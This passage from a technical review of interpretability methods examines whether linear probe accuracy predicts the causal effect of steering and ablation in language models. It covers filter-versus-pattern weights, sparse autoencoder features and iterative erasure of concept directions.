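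When the method was fitted on one domain and applied to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high while control over the model's answer fell sharply. Some of what identifies a category must therefore be common to several domains but give little control outside the domain where the method was fitted.

### When steering fails to correct errors

Several studies found a signal that predicts a model's mistakes and then tried to use it to correct them. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions each. They trained probes to predict whether an answer would be wrong, then steered each model along the resulting direction at six strengths, three positive and three negative. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected a single wrong answer.

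Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may only correlate with errors, or that the steering may have been badly calibrated. The models may also never have learned the answers. Their accuracy ranged from 10% to 64%, and changing a signal about reliability cannot supply a missing fact. Even when a model has learned the fact, adding the same vector on every question does not indicate which answer is right. A model could also use such a signal for a different purpose, such as determining whether to answer at all. Kumaran and colleagues found that raising or lowering Gemma's confidence strongly changed how often it abstained, and an experiment that counted only corrected answers would have missed this.

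The exact zero is also suspicious. The seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers, and changing that many should make a few right by luck. The rate stayed at zero even when the models sampled their words at random, which alone normally turns some wrong answers into right ones. So the steering may have hardly changed the answers. Roy and colleagues do not report how often it changed them, or whether the same code could steer a behaviour already known to respond to steering. Their probes were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, so anyone who thinks only strong separation predicts an effect would have expected a null result.

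In the three-number model, steering can change a signal that the model uses and still not improve accuracy. Suppose we add 2 to h2 for every statement. The model now gets almost every true statement right, including nearly all those it used to get wrong, but it also calls 84% of false statements true, so its accuracy falls from 84% to 58%. The answers still move exactly as they should if the model uses h2, so the right test is whether they move in the predicted direction, rather than whether accuracy improves.

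*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) avoided the problem of missing facts by choosing errors on questions that the model could usually answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered each medical exam question ten times. If at least six answers were correct, Liu labelled the long wrong ones as "overthinking". A probe distinguished overthinking answers from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. A second probe distinguished overthinking answers from correct ones with 81.5% accuracy.

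Liu then tried 29 configurations of steering with a fixed vector, on up to 1,273 test questions. None reliably improved accuracy. This time the steering clearly affected the model. It changed 38–56% of the answers in the conditions where Liu compared them, and the same code successfully steered refusals. The table shows the main results and those of other interventions on the same signal.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy, in points |
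|---|---|
| Steer along the direction for the type of failure | −0.2 |
| Steer along the direction shared by all failures | −12.1 |
| Ablate the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Ablate a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |
| Apply a small trained network to the hidden state | +2.8 |

The ablation is the most relevant test of whether the model uses the direction. Removing the direction made the model worse, while removing a random direction made no difference on average. So the model probably depends on something along this direction, even though no fixed shift along it corrected the errors. The evidence is only moderately strong. The drop was about two standard deviations from the average for random directions, whose results had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A rescaled version of the ablation caused a drop of 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

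Liu found that 88% of the overthinking direction coincides with the general difference between correct and incorrect answers. Steering along it may therefore disturb the reasoning that produces correct answers, so that new errors cancel out the corrections. Timing may also contribute. The probe read the hidden state at the end of a finished answer. A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason, reached only 54% (chance was 50%). The signal seems to build up during the answer, so there may be little to correct at the start.

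A failure to correct errors is thus weak evidence that a model does not use a signal. The evidence is stronger if the model has learned the right answers, the intervention demonstrably changes the output, and the signal could plausibly control the outcome. Liu's experiment met the first two conditions, but the ablation still suggested that the direction plays some part.

A weak probe does not fully explain Liu's results either. Steering with the stronger probe (81.5% accuracy) changed the model's accuracy by a non-significant 1.5 points. Across individual questions, the probe's confidence did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002).

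### The case for a threshold

The most careful argument that strong separation predicts a causal effect comes from the capitulation study described earlier and a larger follow-up. In both, the researchers asked a model a trivia question, replied to a correct answer with something like "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and recorded whether the model switched to a wrong answer (a flip) or kept the correct one (a hold).

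They used matched questions, which had produced at least one flip and one hold, to avoid finding a direction that only separates hard questions from easy ones. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state before a hold from the average before a flip, then averaged these differences over questions. They applied the safeguards described earlier, including the positive control. A direction passed if its AUROC on held-out questions was at least 0.70 and at least two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

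In September 2026, Aamir and Bin Adil applied this protocol to two small models, whose directions scored 0.582 and 0.548. The second direction, from Llama-3.2-1B, scored 0.708 on the questions used to compute it, which would have been enough to pass the 0.70 threshold.

In November, the same two researchers extended the study to eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 568 questions and five wordings of each type of objection. The positive control scored 1.000 in every model. The five models below 7 billion parameters scored between 0.569 and 0.678 and failed, while the three larger ones passed with 0.710, 0.720 and 0.778. All but the smallest model scored higher than they did with shuffled labels, so seven of the eight directions would have passed if the only criterion had been significance.

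They ablated the direction at every layer in three models, including one that had failed, and measured flips on questions not used to compute the direction.

| Model | AUROC | Questions | Flips before ablation | Change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

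Removing the best-separated direction prevented about a quarter of the flips, while removing any of the others had no clear effect. The model withdrew its answer without giving another about as often as before, so it was keeping its original answer more often. Aamir and Adil conclude that how far a direction's separation score exceeds the threshold predicts whether removing the direction changes behaviour.

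These results only partly support the claim that a higher separation score predicts a larger causal effect. Llama's direction has a higher AUROC than the smaller Qwen model's, but its estimated effect has the wrong sign. Even if the effects had increased with AUROC across all three models, that would be weak evidence, because three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six.

All three intervals overlap, but the effects could still differ, so it is better to calculate the differences between them. Assuming roughly normal errors, the effects in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differ by 6.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 11.1, so they probably do differ. The effects in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B differ by 2.7 points, but the interval runs from about −2.6 to 8.0, so the data do not show whether there is a real difference. The interval for the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B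 itself also includes a reduction of 4.8 points, which is the effect found in Qwen2.5-7B. The study therefore does not establish that the direction that failed the bar has no causal role, although the researchers say that it does nothing.

The AUROCs are uncertain too. Each question has at most four scored episodes, so the 0.778 was computed from at most 300 episodes and the 0.710 from at most 336. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.03 for each, even before allowing for the similarity between episodes of the same question. The 0.068 gap between them is less than twice the standard error of their difference. Each score also comes from the model's best-scoring layer, and choosing that layer raises the score somewhat.

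The three models differ in more than their AUROCs. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B come from different companies and respond differently to objections. The ablation software also made the Llama model fall into repetitive loops in 13% of episodes, whether or not the direction was ablated. A direction computed from few examples may also miss most of the signal, and a new probe could then still find the signal after the ablation. In that case, a null result would reflect a poor estimate of the direction, and the model might still use the signal.

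The protocol could inflate AUROC because it used each type of objection only once per question, so the matched flips and holds always followed different types. A direction could separate them partly by detecting the wording of the objection. Aamir and Adil saw signs of this in the first layer, which is probably too early to encode whether the model will give in. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of that layer's attention heads scored above their own shuffled-label thresholds. The researchers also computed a separate direction for each type of objection. These directions all partly aligned with one another, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but some similarities in Qwen2.5-7B were as low as 0.10.

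As a control for the ablation, they used the failed direction in another model. They did not ablate random directions in Qwen2.5-7B, so their results do not show how much an arbitrary ablation changes its flip rate.

### Evidence from more behaviours and layers

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about its behaviour and personality. Each set had its own direction, the mean difference between answers that match the behaviour and answers that do not. Steering worked more reliably when the two kinds of answers lay further apart along this direction, and when the differences between individual pairs of answers pointed in similar directions.

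This supports the predictive value of separation better than three ablations do, because the model and the method stay the same while the behaviour varies. Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That would explain both findings, since a behaviour that corresponds to one direction will tend to have well-separated examples and to respond to steering along that direction.

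Separation is less reliable for choosing which layer to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares probe accuracy with the benefit of steering across the layers of speech models. In Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, the rank correlation between the two was 0.004 for the speaker's gender. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, and steering helped most at layer 23. In HuBERT, a speech model from Meta, the correlation was 0.64 for the speaker's age, and the best layer was 13 for the probe and 12 for steering.

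A different measure of readability predicts causal effects better. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the model's own output map instead of training a linear probe. A model normally applies this map to its last hidden state to choose the next word. Billa applied it to the hidden states of earlier layers and scored each layer by how often the correct answer ranked first. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the best score over all layers predicted how strongly steering could raise the probability of the chosen answer, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

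Information that only a trained network could read was much less useful. For sequences such as the days of the week, a small network recovered the next word from layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B with 91% accuracy, while the model's own output map recovered nothing before layer 18. Steering had no effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 24. Billa explains that steering changes the answer when the output map turns the added vector into a higher score for the intended word. His measure predicts steering well because it includes part of the causal path from the hidden state to the output. AUROC includes none of this path, so the result doesn't show that AUROC would predict steering equally well.

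*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tests the same idea by restricting linear probes to directions in which changes strongly affect later computation. Across 50 concepts, the median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering along the restricted probes worked much better. Much of the difference between the two classes evidently lies in directions that hardly affect the rest of the network. A difference of a few points in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which of two probes has found a direction that affects the output.

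These results fit the limited claim that better separation makes successful steering more likely when researchers compute directions in the same way for many behaviours in one model. The evidence does not support a general threshold above which a direction is likely to affect behaviour. In Sakata and colleagues' results, 80% accuracy came with 12% control in one model, and 75% accuracy came with 53% control in another.

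To settle whether a high AUROC predicts a causal effect, researchers could test directions for dozens of behaviours in one model, with AUROCs ranging from near 0.5 to near 1. They would apply the same ablation and the same push to each direction, compare the results with those for random directions, and measure the behaviour that the label describes. Repeating this in several models would show whether the same AUROC threshold applies to all of them. The researchers could also take a direction that has a causal effect, such as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, and add random noise until its AUROC falls to 0.71 and then to 0.63. If the effect disappeared, a poor estimate of the direction would be enough to explain the null results in the other models.

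Such an experiment would need about eight times as many questions per model as the capitulation study to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.7 points between the two Qwen models. A cheaper first step would be to finish the test in Qwen2.5-14B. Its direction passed with a score of 0.720, and the plan required an ablation, but Aamir and Adil postponed it when they reached their spending limit. They predict that the ablation will have no effect.

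## Why the best detector is often not the best direction for steering

A linear probe and a steering vector both have one number for each dimension of the hidden state, so researchers often train a probe and then steer by adding its weights to the state. This can have little effect even when the probe is very accurate and the model uses the signal it detects. Training selects weights that make the probe's score more accurate, and some of them may do so only by cancelling noise. When the weights are added to the state, all of them change what later layers receive, including the ones that only cancel noise in the score.

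### Weights that cancel noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained this problem to researchers who record brain activity. Suppose one sensor picks up a signal y together with interference n, such as a heartbeat, while another sensor picks up only the interference:

x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

Since x₁ − x₂ = y, the weights (1, −1) recover the signal y perfectly. The x₂ sensor records none of the signal, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as the x₁ sensor's. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

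Let x₁ and x₂ be a network's hidden state (separate from the three-number model), let y be a label of +1 or −1, and give n a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the output is x₁. The average state is (1, 0) for positives and (−1, 0) for negatives, so the mean difference points along (1, 0), and a unit step in that direction raises the output by 1. A unit step along the probe's weights, (0.71, −0.71), raises the output by only 0.71 because the rest of the step changes x₂, which doesn't affect the output.

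| Direction | AUROC | Effect of a unit step if the output is x₁ | Effect if the output is x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe, (1, −1) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column describes a different network, which cancels the noise itself, and there the probe's direction steers better. The best direction for steering therefore depends on both how the hidden states are arranged and how later layers combine their numbers, so researchers have to measure how well each direction steers.

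The probe's score is a poor measure of how far steering has moved the output. Raising the score from −1, its value for negatives, to +1, its value for positives, takes a step of length 1.41 along the weights. That step raises x₁ by 1, half the distance between the class averages, so the output moves only halfway, even though the probe would now classify the state as a typical positive.

The loss is larger in another example by Haufe and colleagues, where the class averages differ only in x₁, but correlated noise in the two sensors makes the best weights proportional to (1, 2). The uninformative sensor, x₂, gets twice the weight of x₁, and a unit step along these weights moves x₁ by only 0.45.

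### Filters and activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a *filter*. The *activation pattern* of the same signal lists how strongly it appears in each number. To get the pattern from the filter w, subtract the average from the hidden states and write each state as

h = a s + ε,

where s = w · h is the score, a is the pattern, and the remainder ε is uncorrelated with s. Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives Cov(h, s) = a Var(s). The left side equals Σ_h w, where Σ_h is the covariance of the hidden states over both classes together. Hence

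a = Σ_h w / Var(s).

For the Fisher discriminant, the best linear detector when both classes are normal with the same covariance, this pattern turns out to be the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker show it as follows. If π is the share of positives, the overall covariance is the covariance within the classes plus a term for the gap between them:

Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π) Δμ Δμᵀ.

Inserting w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ gives

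Σ_h w = [1 + π(1 − π) Δμᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ] Δμ.

The bracket is a single number, so Σ_h w points along Δμ. The pattern formula also works in the two-sensor example, where Σ_h has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying Σ_h by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the direction of the mean difference.

The filter and the pattern generally point in different directions unless the numbers in the hidden state are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance of the hidden states recovers the pattern. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does this with magnetic brain recordings, because decoders often give weight to sources that carry no relevant signal.

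High accuracy doesn't pin down a direction either. In the study of medical exam errors, Liu compared trained probe weights with vectors computed by contrasting groups of answers. Both sorted answers into three classes with about 51% accuracy (chance was near a third), yet they pointed in different directions. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes for truth with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. But when they listed the 30 SAE features with the largest weights in each probe, the list for the most heavily regularised probe had almost nothing in common with the list for the unregularised one. (The features on both lists made up 7% of all those on either.)

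### From the best probe to the mean difference

Earlier studies had compared a trained probe with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker also tested the directions in between. They computed

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for the variation within each class. As λ grows, the correction fades and w_λ turns into the mean difference. They expressed λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, so that the same multiple is comparable across models.

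They tested 14 such directions in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at one middle layer of each model. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA's true and false answers and measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops and measured how far steering shifted the next word from negative to positive after "Overall, the experience was". They compared the directions when their side effects on neutral text were equal.

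The directions near λ = τ were the best probes in all six combinations of model and concept, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest at larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ. The table shows the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Steering effect at λ = τ | Same, with matched texts |
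|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

In the main experiment, sentiment looked like an exception. The best sentiment probes, at τ or 3τ, steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. But the probe had read the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test with the probe reading the steering prompt. The direction at λ = τ then steered much worse than the mean difference, and the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. This suggests that a direction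 computed from one kind of text can be a poor guide to steering on another.

The matched test also produced a new exception for truthfulness, where matching the texts meant dropping an instruction from the steering prompt. In Gemma, this cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds, and the direction at λ = τ now steered better than the mean difference. The size of the probe's disadvantage therefore depends on the prompt. Even in this case, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

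That ordering is the most stable result. In a separate run with ten layers per model and six directions, it held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA, where pushing along the mean difference did not make true answers more likely. The 60 combinations are not independent, since they come from only three models and two datasets. The criterion also allowed the best ranges for probing and steering to overlap, though they did not overlap in 55 of the 59. The pattern was weaker for a third concept, questions the model cannot answer. Pushing Qwen and Gemma along the best probe made them abstain about as often as pushing them along the mean difference.

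A simple calculation explains most of the steering results. Suppose a push affects the answer only through its component along the mean difference. Its effect relative to the mean difference's is then

(relative length of the push) × cos(w_λ, Δμ).

The directions with the strongest correction had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. The side-effect limit allowed pushes along them to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, which was too little to compensate. Predictions that counted only the component along the mean difference correlated with the measured effects across the 14 directions at 0.91 or above in every case, but were less accurate about their size. For sentiment, intermediate directions steered better than predicted, so components at right angles to the mean difference must matter there too.

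If later layers combined the numbers in the state as the best probe does, a push along the probe's weights would have a larger effect than any other push of the same length, as in the last column of the example with x₁ and x₂. For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, the push had a much smaller effect, so the later layers of these models probably don't cancel noise the way the probe does.

### A poor probe that steers

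Gemma's mean difference hardly separates the classes, with an AUROC of 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment. Yet in the main experiment, steering along it multiplied the ratio of the true answer's likelihood to that of the best false answer by about 1.75 on average, nearly the same factor as in Qwen (1.8) and more than in LLaMA (1.4).

In the example with two numbers, raising the standard deviation of n from 2 to 10 lowers the AUROC of the mean difference from 0.76 to 0.56. A unit step along the mean difference still raises the output by 1, because the added noise makes the classes harder to tell apart but doesn't change how the output depends on x₁.

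This matters when AUROC is used to choose which directions to test with an intervention. The threshold of 0.70 that Aamir and Bin Adil set for their own mean differences would have rejected both of Gemma's directions untested. Correcting for the covariance would have raised the AUROC to about 0.97, so a low AUROC for the mean difference doesn't even show that the hidden state lacks the information.

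Filters and patterns also transfer differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models. A steering vector is a change in the state, so the map from model A to model B transfers it. A probe turns a state into a score, so using A's probe in B requires first mapping B's states back to A. When they transferred Gemma's mean difference to the other two models as a steering vector, it had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences. When they transferred the same vector as if it were a probe, its effect was between −13% and 7%.

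Probes also transferred better. They kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, while the mean difference kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. Part of this gap is an artefact of AUROC, which changes little near its maximum. The probes kept 65% to 79% of their d′, which was still a larger share than steering kept in 9 of 12 comparisons.

### Features that detect words and features that produce them

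Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature that detects a word does not necessarily make the model write that word. The encoder acts as a filter and the decoder supplies the direction that steering adds, which seems to avoid the choice between filter and pattern. But a feature's name usually comes from the texts that activate it, so the name may not describe what steering with the feature does.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures the two roles separately in two Gemma 2 models. The researchers passed each feature's decoder direction through the model's output map and listed the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the *output score*, they strongly amplified the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured the rise in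 probability of the best-ranked token in the list, giving more weight to higher ranks.

They scored 100 random features from every layer. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have the reverse. Few features scored high on both. A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

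The "primary" feature shows why a low output score is not evidence that the model ignores a feature. Later layers evidently responded to it as information about the preceding word, so an experimenter who only counted how often the model wrote "primary" would have missed the effect.

Selecting only the features with the highest output scores improved steering, raising the average number of listed tokens in the steered texts from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test favours the output score, since both measure whether the model produces the same listed tokens.

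AxBench provides a more independent test. In this benchmark, a language model rates steered texts for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over previously published AxBench scores for SAE features, but their rerun without any feature selection also scored higher than the published results. Compared with that rerun, selecting features by their effect raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31 (a factor of 1.2).

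### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari and colleagues looked for the same split inside a single probe. They took a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B with an AUROC of 0.98 and broke it into SAE features, using statements that the model judged while instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked the features first by |w · d_i|, which measures how closely a feature's direction lines up with the probe, and then by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the feature's activation would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False".

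The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features, compared with about 2 expected by chance. The researchers then ablated 16 features at a time. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped the answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for features near the top of the probe ranking alone and 1% for random features. The probe's reading changed most when they removed the probe-only features. When they ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap between the shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%.

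They also compared other ways of choosing 16 features, averaged over five runs.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

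The top row is the most informative. Tiwari and colleagues chose its features only by how much they contribute to the probe's score on real statements, without using the model's output. A feature can align closely with the probe and still contribute nothing if it is rarely active. Only three of these 16 features were also among the 16 best aligned with the probe. Similarly, in the brain recordings, weights become informative once we combine them with how the measured numbers vary.

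Ablating the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, about as many as removing the features in the top row, so the direction did influence the answers. But the experiment shows that a probe's largest weights are a bad guide to which features produce its effect.

It is less clear that the flips involve truth. On 800 statements, removing the features high on both rankings turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Before the removal, 710 of the 800 answers were "True", so most answers could only flip to "False". Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign that the features carry the truth signal, but removing features that favour "True" whatever the statement would produce the same flips. Mean ablation would distinguish these explanations, because it keeps whatever is constant across statements.

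### One feature at several strengths

A feature's label can also mislead because the feature's effect changes with steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied features that are active when small chat models talk about themselves. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts". If the label described its effect, amplifying the feature should produce more disclaimers.

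| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At +500, the model often replaced them with musings about contemplation and the nature of thought. But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of repetition, compared with 89 without steering. A standard check for loops and very short replies flagged none of the 96. In Qwen, the change of effect is therefore hard to separate from general damage.

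A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gives cleaner evidence. Suppressing it reduced disclaimers from 97% of answers to 61%, as expected from its label. But it also raised the share of answers written as "we" from 6% to 100%, which the label gave no reason to expect. The text remained about as varied as normal. Such cases may be uncommon. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no further switch that left the text coherent, but the screen could have missed some because Qwen's text broke down so readily.

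Suppressing any one of three features in Qwen left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength sometimes replaced their content with placeholders, such as "Tomato Vc. 100+" in a list of ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 texts. Random directions that disturbed the hidden state equally produced placeholders in 6 of 2,400 texts, and five other sets of three features produced none in 360. Some of those other sets damaged the text more in other ways, so the original three stand out for the kind of damage they cause. Steering one feature may fail because other features make up for the change.

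### What to test after a failed push

If a push along a probe's weights has no visible effect, the model may not use the signal, or the push may have been too weak in the direction that affects the answers. The cosine between the weights and the mean difference helps to estimate, before the experiment, whether the push will be too weak. Suppose the cosine is 0.25 and a push along the mean difference would change 20% of the answers. If only the component along the mean difference affects the answers, a push of equal length along the weights would change about 5%, and detecting an effect a quarter as large takes roughly 16 times as many examples. A null result from a small test is then very weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal. The evidence is stronger if the cosine is close to 1, or if a push along the mean difference also had no visible effect under the same side-effect limit.

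The mean difference is usually the better direction to try first. It should be computed from hidden states at the same prompts and token position where steering will be applied, because changing these changed the sentiment results. Anyone who has only the probe can multiply its weights by the covariance of the hidden states instead. A few directions between the mean difference and the probe's weights are also worth trying, choosing the best on one set of examples and measuring its effect on another. For SAE features, the output score requires only one steered run per feature. In each case, testing several strengths and examining the resulting text broadly reduces the risk of missing an effect that the label didn't predict.

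A failure to steer along the mean difference is not conclusive either, because that direction includes every difference between the classes, whether or not the model uses it. In the three-number model, a unit step along the mean difference, (0.95, 0.32, 0), raises the output by only 0.32. A unit step along the Fisher discriminant, (0.8, 0.6, 0), raises it by 0.6, so here the better detector also steers better. Both directions have a large component along h1, which the model does not use. More data would not remove this component, because h1 does follow the label. Distributed alignment search can avoid the h1 component, but the h3 example showed that a large effect on the output is not enough to identify the signal the model uses.

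## Did the removal take out the signal, and nothing else?

A removal test shows that a model needs a piece of information only if the removal takes out all of that information and nothing else the model needs. Either condition can fail, and either failure can make the test overstate or understate how much the model needs the information.

If the removal leaves some of the information behind, the model may use what is left and show no damage. The remaining information can also make the model's answers worse, as when ablating the Fisher discriminant left the three-number model right only 20% of the time. If the removal takes out too much, the model may fail because it lost something unrelated. It may also seem unharmed, if the removal also takes out something that was causing wrong answers and the two effects cancel.

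### Training a new probe after the ablation

The simplest check is to train a new probe on the ablated hidden states. Jiang shows why the new probe often still predicts the label, using a state that contains the label twice, h = (y, y). Suppose the original probe reads the first number. Ablating its direction turns the state into (0, y), so the original probe gives every example the same score. But a new probe can read the label from the second number without error.

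The effect on the model depends on which numbers its later layers use. Accuracy collapses if they use only the first number, and nothing changes if they use only the second. If they add the two, the output shrinks from 2y to y and every answer stays the same, even though the model uses the removed number. Measuring the size of the output as well as accuracy helps to detect this case.

Jiang concludes that ablating one direction cannot show whether a model needs the label. It can still be informative about the direction itself. In the three-number model, setting h1 to 0 leaves accuracy at 84%, and a new probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.92 by reading h2. We can infer that the model does not use h1, but it would be wrong to infer that it does not use truth. Setting h2 to 0 reduces the model to guessing while a new probe scores 0.998, so the model depends on h2 even though its hidden state still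 contains the answer. The earlier finding that bracket-matching transformers can do without nesting depth also needs to be checked with a new probe before we can extend it beyond the ablated directions.

### What more thorough erasure found

Jiang ran the check on small networks with four layers and 128 numbers in each hidden state. Each network learned to track one of three things: whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones so far (parity), the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements (permutations), or how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. Jiang trained five architectures four times on each task, for a total of 60 networks. After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of them.

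Jiang then used INLP to keep removing directions until a new probe did no better than chance, up to a limit of 100. The loss in the table is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that disappeared, averaged over the four runs. (The LSTM is an older recurrent architecture.)

| Task and architecture | Directions removed | New probe afterwards | Chance | Loss | Loss with random directions |
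|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 66% | 50% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51% | 50% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 86% | 50% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18% | 17% | 98.1% | 2.1% |
| Nesting depth, transformer | 100 | 31% | 9% | 93.2% | 58.6% |

On parity and permutations, erasure reduced performance by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 4%. Ablating a single direction had reduced it by 0 to 4.9%. An appendix gives larger losses from ablating one direction on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the exact size of the difference between erasure and single-direction ablation is uncertain.

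We can tell which result is right because the tested layer was the last one in nearly all of these networks. Only a normalisation step and the output layer come after it, so the answer has to come from that layer's hidden state. A near-zero loss there must therefore mean that the ablation left other copies of the label in place, not that the network doesn't use the label.

The erasure was also incomplete in five of the ten combinations, where a new probe still did clearly better than chance afterwards. The LSTM lost nearly all its accuracy on parity, yet a new probe could still read parity 86% of the time. By Jiang's argument, this shows that the network depends on the removed directions, but it doesn't show what the network would do if the label were fully erased.

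In one of the Mamba networks, by contrast, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, yet the network solved parity as well as before. Since this was its last layer, the output layer must still have received the parity in a form the probe missed. The normalisation step may have amplified a faint remnant of the signal.

For nesting depth, 100 directions make up most of the hidden state, so removing even 100 random ones does great damage. The comparison is clearer with only 32 directions, where erasure reduced the transformer's performance by 83% and removing random directions reduced it by 4%.

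Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained language models, Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. After Jiang removed up to 256 directions, Mamba lost 89% of its above-chance accuracy on parity and Pythia lost 71%. When the directions were random, they lost 1% and 2%. But the probe fell to chance before the 256-direction limit in only 4 of 16 runs, counting both parity and nesting depth. Jiang treats the losses as a lower bound on the loss from complete erasure. That is plausible but not guaranteed, since ablating only the Fisher discriminant does more damage to the three-number model than removing both h1 and h2.

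A new probe can also confirm that an erasure worked. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues retrained probes after removing coarse part-of-speech information from BERT. Accuracy fell from 92% to 24% with mean projection and to 26% with LEACE, both below the 32% from always guessing the most common class.

### Directions that hardly vary, and layers that mislead

Sometimes an ablation removes almost nothing. Researchers often rescale each number in the hidden state to a standard deviation of 1 before they train a probe. To apply the probe's weights to the original states, they divide each weight by that number's standard deviation:

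w_i = w_i(rescaled) / σ_i.

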